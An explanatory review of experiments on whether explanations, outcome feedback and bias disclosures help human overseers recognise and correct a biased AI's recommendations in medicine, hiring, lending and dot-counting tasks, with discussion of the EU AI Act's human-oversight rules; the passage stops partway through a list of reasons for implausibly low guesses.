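# How explanations and feedback affect people's recognition of an AI's bias

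## What counts as recognising an AI's bias?

Hospitals, courts, banks and employers use AI systems that give a score or recommendation to a person, who then decides. The person is there partly to catch the system's errors, including those it repeatedly makes in the same direction. To test whether people catch them, researchers give participants advice from an AI with a bias known to the researchers, add an explanation, feedback or extra time to think, and compare the decisions.

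One example of the difficulty is an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a hospital that automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the decision involved the patient's doctor, who received some background data and had to consider whether the programme would help. The scores understated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

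A doctor would have seen little sign of this bias in any single case. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and because Black patients have worse access to care, health systems spend less on them at the same level of illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, which summarises the research, Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have similar costs, so anyone who checked the scores against later bills would have found them accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of almost 50,000 patients and could compare scores with illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

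### Systematic error, social bias and proxies

Researchers call an AI's errors a bias when they are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same direction for a kind of case. Random errors scatter around the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 100 in each of four cases. An AI that estimates 93, 108, 96 and 103 is wrong every time, but its errors add up to zero. An AI that estimates 84, 91, 88 and 89 is 12 too low on average, and anyone who knows this can add 12 to each estimate and get much closer to the right answer. To recognise a bias, people need to see several estimates and have some idea of the right answers.

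A bias is social when it disadvantages people because of their sex, ethnicity, age or a similar trait. Many biases are not social. For example, some experiments ask participants how many dots are in a picture, where a bias treats nobody unfairly and the right answer can't be disputed.

A protected feature is a trait such as sex. A proxy feature is another item of data that correlates with the trait and can stand in for it, so deleting the protected feature may leave the bias in place. (In the hospital case, cost stood in for what the algorithm should have predicted, not for a trait of the patient.) Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss parole in a 2020 essay that appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A developer can remove ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing.

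Proxies also differ in how obvious they are. For an experiment on predicting people's occupations from short biographies, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, collected the words that best predicted gender. The list included "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering". Someone who learns that an AI relied on "wife" has more reason to be suspicious than someone who learns that it relied on "engineering", which looks like ordinary evidence about a job.

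### What researchers show the decision-maker

Most of the aids in these experiments fall into seven types. The examples below are invented, and all but the heatmap concern a bank whose AI recommends granting or refusing loans.

| Aid | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the method | "The system compares each applicant with past borrowers." |
| List of influential features | "Main factors: income, time in current job, postcode." |
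| Heatmap | Red shading over the part of a chest X-ray that most raised the score |
| Counterfactual | "If income had been £4,000 higher, the system would have recommended approval." |
| Written rationale | "The applicant changes jobs often, which suggests an unstable income." |
| Outcome feedback | "This applicant repaid the loan in full." |
| Summary of errors by group | "The system wrongly refuses 30% of women who would repay, and 15% of men." |

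The first five are explanations, which give information about how the AI works in general or why it produced a particular output. Researchers call a description of the method "global" because it is general, and the other four "local" because they usually concern one case. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. The rationale about changing jobs would be unfaithful if the postcode had produced the score, however sensible the rationale sounded. Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, so that the words they highlighted would be the ones that affected its output.

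How much a counterfactual can reveal depends on what it changes. Kusner and Loftus imagine an algorithm that decides on work visas, and ask whether it would have granted the same person a visa if they had been Christian. That question directly tests for discrimination, while a counterfactual about income does not, even if it is true.

Outcome feedback shows people the right answer after they have decided, but they have to work out any pattern themselves. Outside the laboratory, this feedback is often incomplete. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A summary of errors by group saves decision-makers from having to count the errors themselves. It is one form of bias disclosure, which is a direct statement that the AI is biased, with or without the direction and size of the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*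 (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a disclosure shown during the decision. People deciding on parole saw the AI's recommendation together with a graphic of the model's supposed ethnic bias.

People may not read these aids. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, and presented the same information about influential features as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent under five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of participants shown that explanation missed it, though the researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well. The people who decided fastest were also no less accurate than the rest. Still, when a study finds that an explanation had no effect,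 the reason may sometimes be that people skipped it.

### Suspecting, knowing and correcting

The doctor in the hospital case could recognise the bias in at least three senses. The first is detection, which means noticing that the AI errs systematically. For this, it is enough to suspect that the scores go wrong for some kinds of patient. The second is knowing the direction and size of the bias, in this case that the scores run low for Black patients, and by roughly how much. I think people forget this step most easily. The third is correction, which means that the decisions themselves get better or fairer. For example, the doctor might end up enrolling more of the people who need the programme.

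Social psychologists drew a similar distinction for biases in people's own judgement. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) wrote that to remove such a bias, people must search for possible biases, find one, have a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to correct for it using that theory. Wanting to be accurate is often not enough, because even careful people may not notice what is swaying them.

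Their experiments also show how correction goes wrong. In the first, 120 students read a speech in favour of a compulsory final exam, by a speaker who had either praised or insulted their university. Students given no instruction favoured the exam more when the speaker was likeable (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). Among students told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, the order slightly reversed (−0.07 for the likeable speaker and 0.23 for the dislikeable one). The instruction did not make students more sensitive to the quality of the arguments, so it probably did not work by making them read more closely. In the second experiment, the speaker's likeability made no difference to students who were thinking hard about the message and had not received the instruction. Students who were thinking hard and had received it corrected for a bias that was not there,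 and found the dislikeable speaker more persuasive.

The students were adjusting their own reactions rather than a machine's advice, so this is only an analogy, but the same thing could happen with an AI. A recruiter who hears only that a system is "biased against women" has to guess how much to correct its advice.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to find out whether people suspect a bias is to ask them. An open question, such as "What did you notice about the advice?", picks up only suspicions that people have already put into words. A direct question, such as "Did the AI estimate too high, too low or neither?", picks up more and tests whether people know the direction of the bias, but it can suggest a bias they hadn't suspected, and they can answer correctly by guessing.

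Schoeffer and colleagues used a variant, fairness ratings. They asked participants how much they agreed that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that the procedures upheld ethical and moral standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. They asked these questions after the task so that the questions could not affect participants' decisions, and they put the most explicit one last. Fairness ratings measure an attitude, and in this experiment lower ratings were associated with more overrides of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

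Other measures look at behaviour. Where the task is to estimate a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then moves to 45% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice, although moving about half of the way would generally be rational when the advice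 is well-meant and independent.

The weight of advice is harder to interpret when the adviser is biased. If the pathologist knows that the AI's estimates run 15 points low, an AI estimate of 60% implies 75%, and the pathologist might sensibly move from 40% to 70%. The weight of advice is then 30/20 = 1.5. Researchers often trim values above 1 down to 1, which makes this skilled correction indistinguishable from blind acceptance. An alternative formula divides the size of the shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1, but here it is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, which looks like partial acceptance.

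For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. To get a first answer, Spillner and colleagues had participants choose, see the AI's advice, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The procedure may itself change behaviour, since an earlier study they cite found that people agree with the AI less often when they commit to an answer before seeing its advice.

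Many studies just count overrides, the decisions that go against the AI's recommendation, but people override for many reasons. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they justified departing from the scores by citing the algorithm's lack of context and heavy use of historical data. These complaints about the tool don't necessarily show that the caseworkers had recognised a bias in it.

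Measuring which recommendations people override is more informative than counting how many they override. Schoeffer and colleagues call an override corrective if the AI was wrong and detrimental if the AI was right. Accuracy is the share of decisions in which people either follow right advice or override wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones) and the criterion (how much evidence a person wants before overriding). Someone who overrides 30% of wrong recommendations and 30% of right ones has no sensitivity. If an explanation raises both figures to 60%, sensitivity is still zero and only the criterion has changed.

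For social bias, researchers also compare outcomes between groups. Daish and colleagues describe three common standards. Demographic parity requires similar outcomes for all groups, which a decision-maker can achieve by selecting unqualified people from one of them. Equality of opportunity requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group. Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates among the unqualified. The last two standards depend on knowing who is qualified, which people may dispute outside the laboratory. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a company that sells a hiring system and tests its fairness against minimum selection rates the company has set for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer would have to accept that test.

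An invented example shows why override counts should be used alongside these other measures. Twenty women and twenty men apply for a job, and ten in each group are qualified. The AI wrongly recommends rejecting six of the qualified women and two of the qualified men, and is right about everyone else. Two recruiters see the recommendations, and one of them also sees an explanation.

| | AI alone | Recruiter with advice | Recruiter with advice and explanation |
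|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | – | 4 | 8 |
| Corrective overrides | – | 2 (1 woman, 1 man) | 4 (2 women, 2 men) |
| Detrimental overrides | – | 2 (1 woman, 1 man) | 4 (2 women, 2 men) |
| Correct decisions | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Qualified women rejected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Qualified men rejected | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gap among the qualified | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
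| Women selected | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Men selected | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gap in selection | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

With the explanation, overrides double. For every qualified applicant the second recruiter saves from rejection, they also save an unqualified one, so accuracy stays at 80%. The overrides are split equally between women and men, so neither gap changes. The second recruiter may well correctly suspect the AI of bias, but has accepted both of the men it wrongly rejected and only two of the six women.

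## Do people notice a biased AI without help?

To find out whether explanations or feedback help people recognise an AI's bias, researchers need to know how many people would recognise it without either. Lawmakers have largely assumed that enough people would.

### The legal assumption

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output correctly, and override it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to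 rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

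An overseer could do everything on this list and still miss a social bias. A biased system may show no anomalies, because it treats people today as it did last year. The hospital algorithm in the previous section predicted costs accurately, as its designers intended. The awareness requirement also concerns the overseer's own habits, not discrimination by the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that this requirement will be hard to enforce, since proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right decision.

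A more basic objection is that people can't do the oversight asked of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, that this assumption is untested, and that most of the evidence contradicts it. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

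Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, and that they shift the blame for harm from agency leaders to front-line staff. Green would instead require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Some of the evidence Green cites is encouraging. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But much of Green's evidence concerns errors in general, or prejudice that people add themselves. A few experiments more directly address the narrower question of whether people notice a bias in the AI.

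### When people know that the AI discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much money to return to someone who had lent them some. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well people did. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

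Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The researchers told the professionals that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a man might have two plus signs next to his gender and a woman two minus signs. Even so, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

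The professionals did not follow either the fair AI or the generic AI very much. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change the outcomes. The professionals favoured women without an AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. Professionals without an AI already showed nationality bias, and the fair AI did not reduce it.

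Everyone with the generic AI knew about its bias, so the experiment can't show how many would have spotted it. It tests whether people correct for a bias they already know about. Money may partly explain the failure to do so. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two when the researchers tested them (about 91% against 85%). A professional who trusted its predictions therefore had a financial reason to accept its discrimination too.

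Interviews with 13 participants suggest that a similar conflict exists at work. They could tell their own biases apart from those of their organisation and society, but they saw their role as representing their employer and seemed unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

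### When people have to find the bias themselves

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave participants no warning of bias. They asked 260 German speakers, mostly students and employees with no experience in human resources, to test a hiring algorithm. There were two rounds, one for a manager job and one for a software developer job. In each, participants saw eight male applicants with a photo, a name, a short career history and a score out of 100, and could change any score with a slider. The algorithm then presented two finalists, and participants said whether they were satisfied.

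Two of the eight applicants had Turkish names, and each had an equally qualified German counterpart. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. The other half saw the Turkish applicants score 10 points lower than their counterparts and never reach the final. This bias was about as easy to spot as possible, because all the evidence was on one page. Nobody explained how the algorithm had calculated the scores.

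At the end, the researchers asked participants directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 who had seen the biased scores, 54 said yes, so nearly 60% missed the bias. Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people missed it more often, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation.

As a group, however, the participants who saw biased scores changed the scores more than the others did (11.8 against 9.5 on the researchers' measure of the size of changes) and were dissatisfied with 60% of the final selections, compared with 50%. Their changes also tended to reduce the bias. The averages in the paper imply that they closed about 6 points of the 10-point gap between the Turkish applicants and their German counterparts. But people who saw the unbiased scores also raised the Turkish applicants relative to their counterparts, by a little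 under 2 points, so only about 4 points of the correction were a response to the bias.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Some raised the Turkish applicants' scores, others lowered them, and a few made changes of more than 60 points. An average correction of 4 points may therefore not be typical of what participants did.

### Reacting to a bias without naming it

Among participants who saw biased scores, those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias afterwards. With 130 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest relationship. Still, it seems that some participants partly corrected a bias that they could not, or would not, name.

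Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest two explanations. Some people may have seen that the algorithm treated Turkish applicants worse but not called this "bias", perhaps because they think of algorithms as neutral. Others may have seen only separate mistakes. For example, a participant might read the CVs of two men with almost the same career, one scored 82 and the other 72, and raise the lower score to 80. This corrects for discrimination, but the participant may never have thought about the men's names.

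This means people may have partly corrected for the bias without first suspecting it or knowing what it was. They probably could do so because the equally qualified German applicant was on the same page. A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time can't make that comparison. Unless they know the pattern, they also can't add 10 points to the next Turkish applicant's score, warn colleagues or tell the company that made the tool what to fix.

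Dissatisfaction with the finalists was more closely linked to naming the bias. In the manager round, 52% of the dissatisfied participants who had seen biased scores reported the bias, compared with 23% of the satisfied ones, and the software developer round was similar. Dissatisfied participants had to choose what the algorithm should give more weight to, which may have made them think about what was wrong. But this did not usually lead them to ethnicity. Across both versions of the algorithm, participants were dissatisfied 286 times, and they asked for more applicants from different backgrounds in only 44 of these cases, compared with 101 for more previous experience.

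People can also be wrong about how much a bias has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a "noisy" one, then rated how much each had influenced their answers. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, and rated the biased and noisy ones about equally. But the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. They seem to have sensed that the biased algorithm deserved less weight, and wrongly believed they had given it less.

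### Recommendations and flags

How the AI words its advice also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was White or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

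Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from a language model, GPT-2. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. Another version treated the groups equally. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Participants in the flag groups saw no flag when the model would have recommended medical help.

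The table shows how the man's identity affected the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means his identity made no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of White men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
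|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs White | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs White | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. People who showed no clear bias when deciding alone became biased when they saw the biased model's recommendations, and clinicians were not clearly better than others at resisting them. Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race directly may not have triggered prejudices that a name or an accent would, so the participants may have been more biased at the start than they appeared.

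There is little sign that anyone noticed the bias in the recommendations. A recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74 if it came from the unbiased model and by 2.82 if it came from the biased one. This is not surprising, because each person saw only eight calls, all about different situations, and had no call about an equally dangerous White man to compare with each call about an African-American man. Even a careful reader who spotted a wrong recommendation could hardly have told from it that the model was biased.

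Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people enough room to use their own judgement, but the non-experts seem to have simply ignored them, since neither model's flags had a clear effect on their decisions. This protected them from the biased model, but it would also have kept them from benefiting from a good one. The clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (an odds ratio of 1.57) but not the biased model's (0.87). The researchers suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the clinicians had noticed that it flagged too many calls, but not necessarily which men it flagged. The uncertainty ranges for the two ratios overlap, so I would not rely much on the difference.

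### When people know what to look for

Some research is more hopeful. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Begüm Çeliktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge report that people see bias more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, describes their nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants in total. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name sounded either African-American or White. The researchers then told them about a finding about how a host's race might bias such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked them to judge, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

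Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, and others saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences. Participants saw more bias when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. Morewedge attributes this to people judging themselves by their thoughts and others by their results. Someone who wasn't thinking about race when choosing a flat concludes that race played no part, but can't look inside an algorithm and has to judge it by the pattern of its ratings.

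Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* also reports that the effect persisted when participants could earn a bonus for agreeing with another person who had judged the same decisions. It also appeared among participants in the disadvantaged group. In the last experiment, people could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and their corrections reduced the actual bias.

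People can see more bias in an algorithm than in themselves and still see too little in both, so this result doesn't show that overseers will catch a biased AI. The researchers also gave these participants two advantages over most overseers by telling them which bias to look for and showing them a whole set of ratings to search for it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about the bias too, and did not correct for it. But they were choosing between applicants for money, with the bias as a side issue, while the Airbnb participants had the ratings in front of them and an explicit chance to correct them.

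### How the question changes the answer

Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers ask about bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach used two yes-or-no questions, which asked whether the AI favoured German applicants and whether it favoured Turkish applicants. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether people noticed the bias during the task or only when asked, and that some may have said yes because it seemed the socially acceptable answer.

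The participants who saw unbiased scores give some idea of how common such answers were. Fifteen of these 130 people (11.5%) also said that the algorithm favoured Germans. If people who noticed nothing said yes equally often in both groups, a standard correction for guessing gives the share who really noticed:

share who noticed = (yes rate with bias − yes rate without bias) / (1 − yes rate without bias)

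The adjusted proportion who noticed the bias is (0.415 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or about 34%, so the proportion who missed it rises from nearly 60% to about two thirds.

The wording could also have made the rate too low. The questions asked about bias "in favour of" a group, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach think asking about bias "against" Turkish applicants might have produced a stronger response. People who saw the unequal treatment but did not consider it a bias would have said no to either wording. In another hiring experiment, described later, only 8 of 294 people reported the bias.

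A high detection rate therefore means little without the share of people who also say yes after seeing an unbiased AI. If a more suggestive question had led 70% of the participants with biased scores to say yes, but also 60% of those with unbiased scores, detection would seem to have risen from 42% to 70%, but by the formula above only 25% would have noticed the bias.

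## Does it help more to explain the algorithm or to reveal the right answer?

Participants in the hiring experiment with German and Turkish applicants were not told how the algorithm had calculated its scores and had no way to find out the right ones. Either piece of information might have helped more people recognise the bias. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) tested both, separately and together. Participants estimated how many dots were in a picture, with advice from an algorithm that guessed too low. This task is less like real hiring or lending, but the results are easier to interpret because each picture has one right answer and people have no prejudices about dots.

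### The task and the algorithm

In December 2021, Biermann and colleagues recruited 1,263 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a new picture containing between 942 and 3,084 dots and had 60 seconds to guess the number, far too little time to count them. They then saw the same picture with the algorithm's estimate and made a final guess. Everyone saw the same pictures and estimates.

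The algorithm estimated the number of dots in a picture by counting the dots in three small squares and multiplying the average by 25, the number of squares needed to cover the picture. Squares with 40, 50 and 54 dots, for example, would give an average of 48 and an estimate of 1,200. This method works well when the dots are evenly spread, but the researchers packed them more densely towards the centre and made the algorithm sample squares from the edges, so its estimates were far too low. Figures in the first version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), imply that the first picture had roughly 1,600 dots and that the algorithm estimated about 600.

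Participants received $0.90 for taking part, plus up to $0.15 for each of their 32 guesses. The bonus fell by $0.0002 for every dot of error, so a guess off by 750 or more dots earned nothing. On average, participants earned $2.33 in about 14 minutes.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first group, of 324 people, had no aid. Another 314 saw an explanation whenever they made their final guess. It included the picture with the algorithm's three squares drawn on it, and a text explaining that the algorithm counted the dots in the squares and used them to predict the total. The explanation did not mention that the estimate was too low, but participants could see that the squares were at the edges, where there were fewer dots. A third group, of 312, got outcome feedback instead: they saw the correct number at the end of each round. The remaining 313 got both the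 explanation and the feedback.

Biermann and colleagues used two measures, both based on natural logarithms:

distance from the advice = |ln(advice) − ln(final guess)|

distance from the truth = |ln(truth) − ln(final guess)|

Reliance is higher when a guess is closer to the advice, and accuracy is higher when it is closer to the truth. The researchers measured these distances with logarithms because they set no upper limit on guesses, and some people typed in enormous numbers. A logarithmic distance depends on the ratio between two numbers. If there are 2,000 dots, guesses of 1,000 and 4,000 are both wrong by a factor of two, so both are 0.69 from the truth.

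### The results

The table shows each group's average distances. The last column converts the distance from the truth into the factor by which a typical guess was wrong.

| Group | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth | Wrong by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.426 | 0.897 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 0.842 | 1.258 | 3.5 |
| Feedback | 0.711 | 0.479 | 1.6 |
| Explanation and feedback | 0.969 | 0.792 | 2.2 |

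The explanation and the feedback each made people rely less on the biased advice, and people who had both relied on it least. But only feedback made people more accurate. Those with the explanation ended up further from the truth. The group with both was about as accurate as the group with neither, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

The explanation also seems to have made people's guesses less accurate when they already had feedback. Typical guesses were wrong by a factor of 1.6 with feedback alone and 2.2 with both. Biermann and colleagues warn that giving decision-makers more help does not always improve their decisions.

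The explanation took a few rounds to have an effect. In the first two rounds, people who saw it still revised their guesses towards the advice on average. From the fourth round on, they moved away from the advice on average in every round, though in several rounds the movement was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why suspicion was not enough

Biermann and colleagues interpret the explanation results as evidence that people could detect the bias but not correct for it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture has 2,000 dots, a participant first guesses 800, and the algorithm estimates 1,200. The table shows four things the participant might do next.

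| Response | Final guess | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the advice and moves most of the way to it | 1,100 | 0.09 | 0.60 | $0 |
| Decides the advice is unreliable and keeps the first guess | 800 | 0.41 | 0.92 | $0 |
| Treats the advice as a minimum and adds 300 | 1,500 | 0.22 | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Realises the advice is much too low and adds 600 | 1,800 | 0.41 | 0.11 | $0.11 |

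The participant who keeps the first guess has detected the algorithm's bias but doesn't know its direction or size. This participant does worse than the one who trusted the algorithm, because the first guess was even further off than the algorithm's advice.

The second and fourth participants end up equally far from the advice in ratio terms, because 800 is two thirds of 1,200 and 1,800 is one and a half times 1,200. Like the weight of advice, this measure of reliance can fail to show a skilled correction.

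The real participants were often in a similar position to the one in the example. Without feedback, the algorithm was closer to the truth than people's first guesses were on average in 14 of the 16 rounds for people with no aid, and in 13 for people with the explanation. In the first round, before anyone had seen any advice, a typical guess was about 400, compared with the algorithm's 600 and a true number of about 1,600. Many people in both groups did better than the algorithm, but someone who abandoned the advice for their own judgement would, on average, have done worse.

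Anyone who understood from the explanation that the squares came from the sparse edges could have concluded that the true number must be higher than the estimate, and used the estimate as a minimum. Biermann and colleagues looked for signs that people did this and found none.

Working out the size of the bias would have been much harder. In the example, the algorithm's squares contain 48 dots on average, while the average for the whole picture is 80. Participants would have had to count the dots in some squares nearer the centre and work out a new average to discover this, because the explanation only showed how the algorithm had arrived at its number.

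Biermann and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people were also overconfident. People may have lost trust in the algorithm when they saw it was flawed, without realising that their own guesses were even worse. The researchers compared this to a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

The 2025 version contains some evidence against the overconfidence account. Biermann and colleagues checked how often people kept their first guess after seeing the advice, and report that the explanation did not lead people to trust their own guesses more. Many people who saw the explanation seem to have just stopped believing the algorithm. They changed their guesses, but the changes did not bring them closer to the truth.

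There is also only indirect evidence that the explanation helped people detect the bias. The researchers inferred detection because people who received the explanation ended up further from the algorithm's advice, but they didn't ask participants what they believed about the algorithm. People could also have moved away from the advice because the explanation confused or annoyed them. Someone who suspected only that the algorithm was crude, without knowing whether it guessed too high or too low, would also move away from it. Biermann and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that participants seemed to recognise a bias but not its size or direction. They gave the example of a doctor who notices that a system for reading medical images behaves oddly with regard to race and gender, but can't tell which group it harms.

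### Did the explanation make people worse?

The versions of the paper describe the effect of the explanation differently, although the averages in the table above are the same in the first version and the 2025 version. In 2022, Biermann and colleagues listed "Explanation hurts performance" as one of their results. Two months later, Walter, one of those colleagues, wrote only that average decisions had not improved, in the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023). *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms* (Biermann, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, says that explanation "does not improve performance" and possibly hurts it. The 2025 paper keeps this wording.

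The change is mainly due to some participants making guesses that were far too low. Of the 20,208 final guesses in the four groups, 1,294 (6.4%) were below 100, although every picture had at least 942 dots. Some people in all four groups guessed zero, but this was much more common with the explanation. Only people given the explanation made a noticeable cluster of guesses between about 10 and 100.

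Measuring error with logarithms gives very low guesses a lot of influence. If there are 2,000 dots, a guess of 50 has a logarithmic error of 3.69, about seven times that of a guess of 1,200. Measured in dots, its error is only about two and a half times as large. A few people who type in very low numbers can therefore make a whole group look inaccurate.

When Biermann and colleagues left out all guesses below 100, the explanation did much less harm, though the effect was still barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The explanation had reduced reliance more than feedback did when all guesses counted, but without the low guesses it reduced reliance less. So some of the apparently healthy distrust of the algorithm came from guesses that nobody could have meant seriously.

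The researchers considered several reasons for the low guesses:

- The explanation may have irritated people, who then typed in nonsense. But guesses of zero became rarer as the experiment went on, and irritation would probably have grown.
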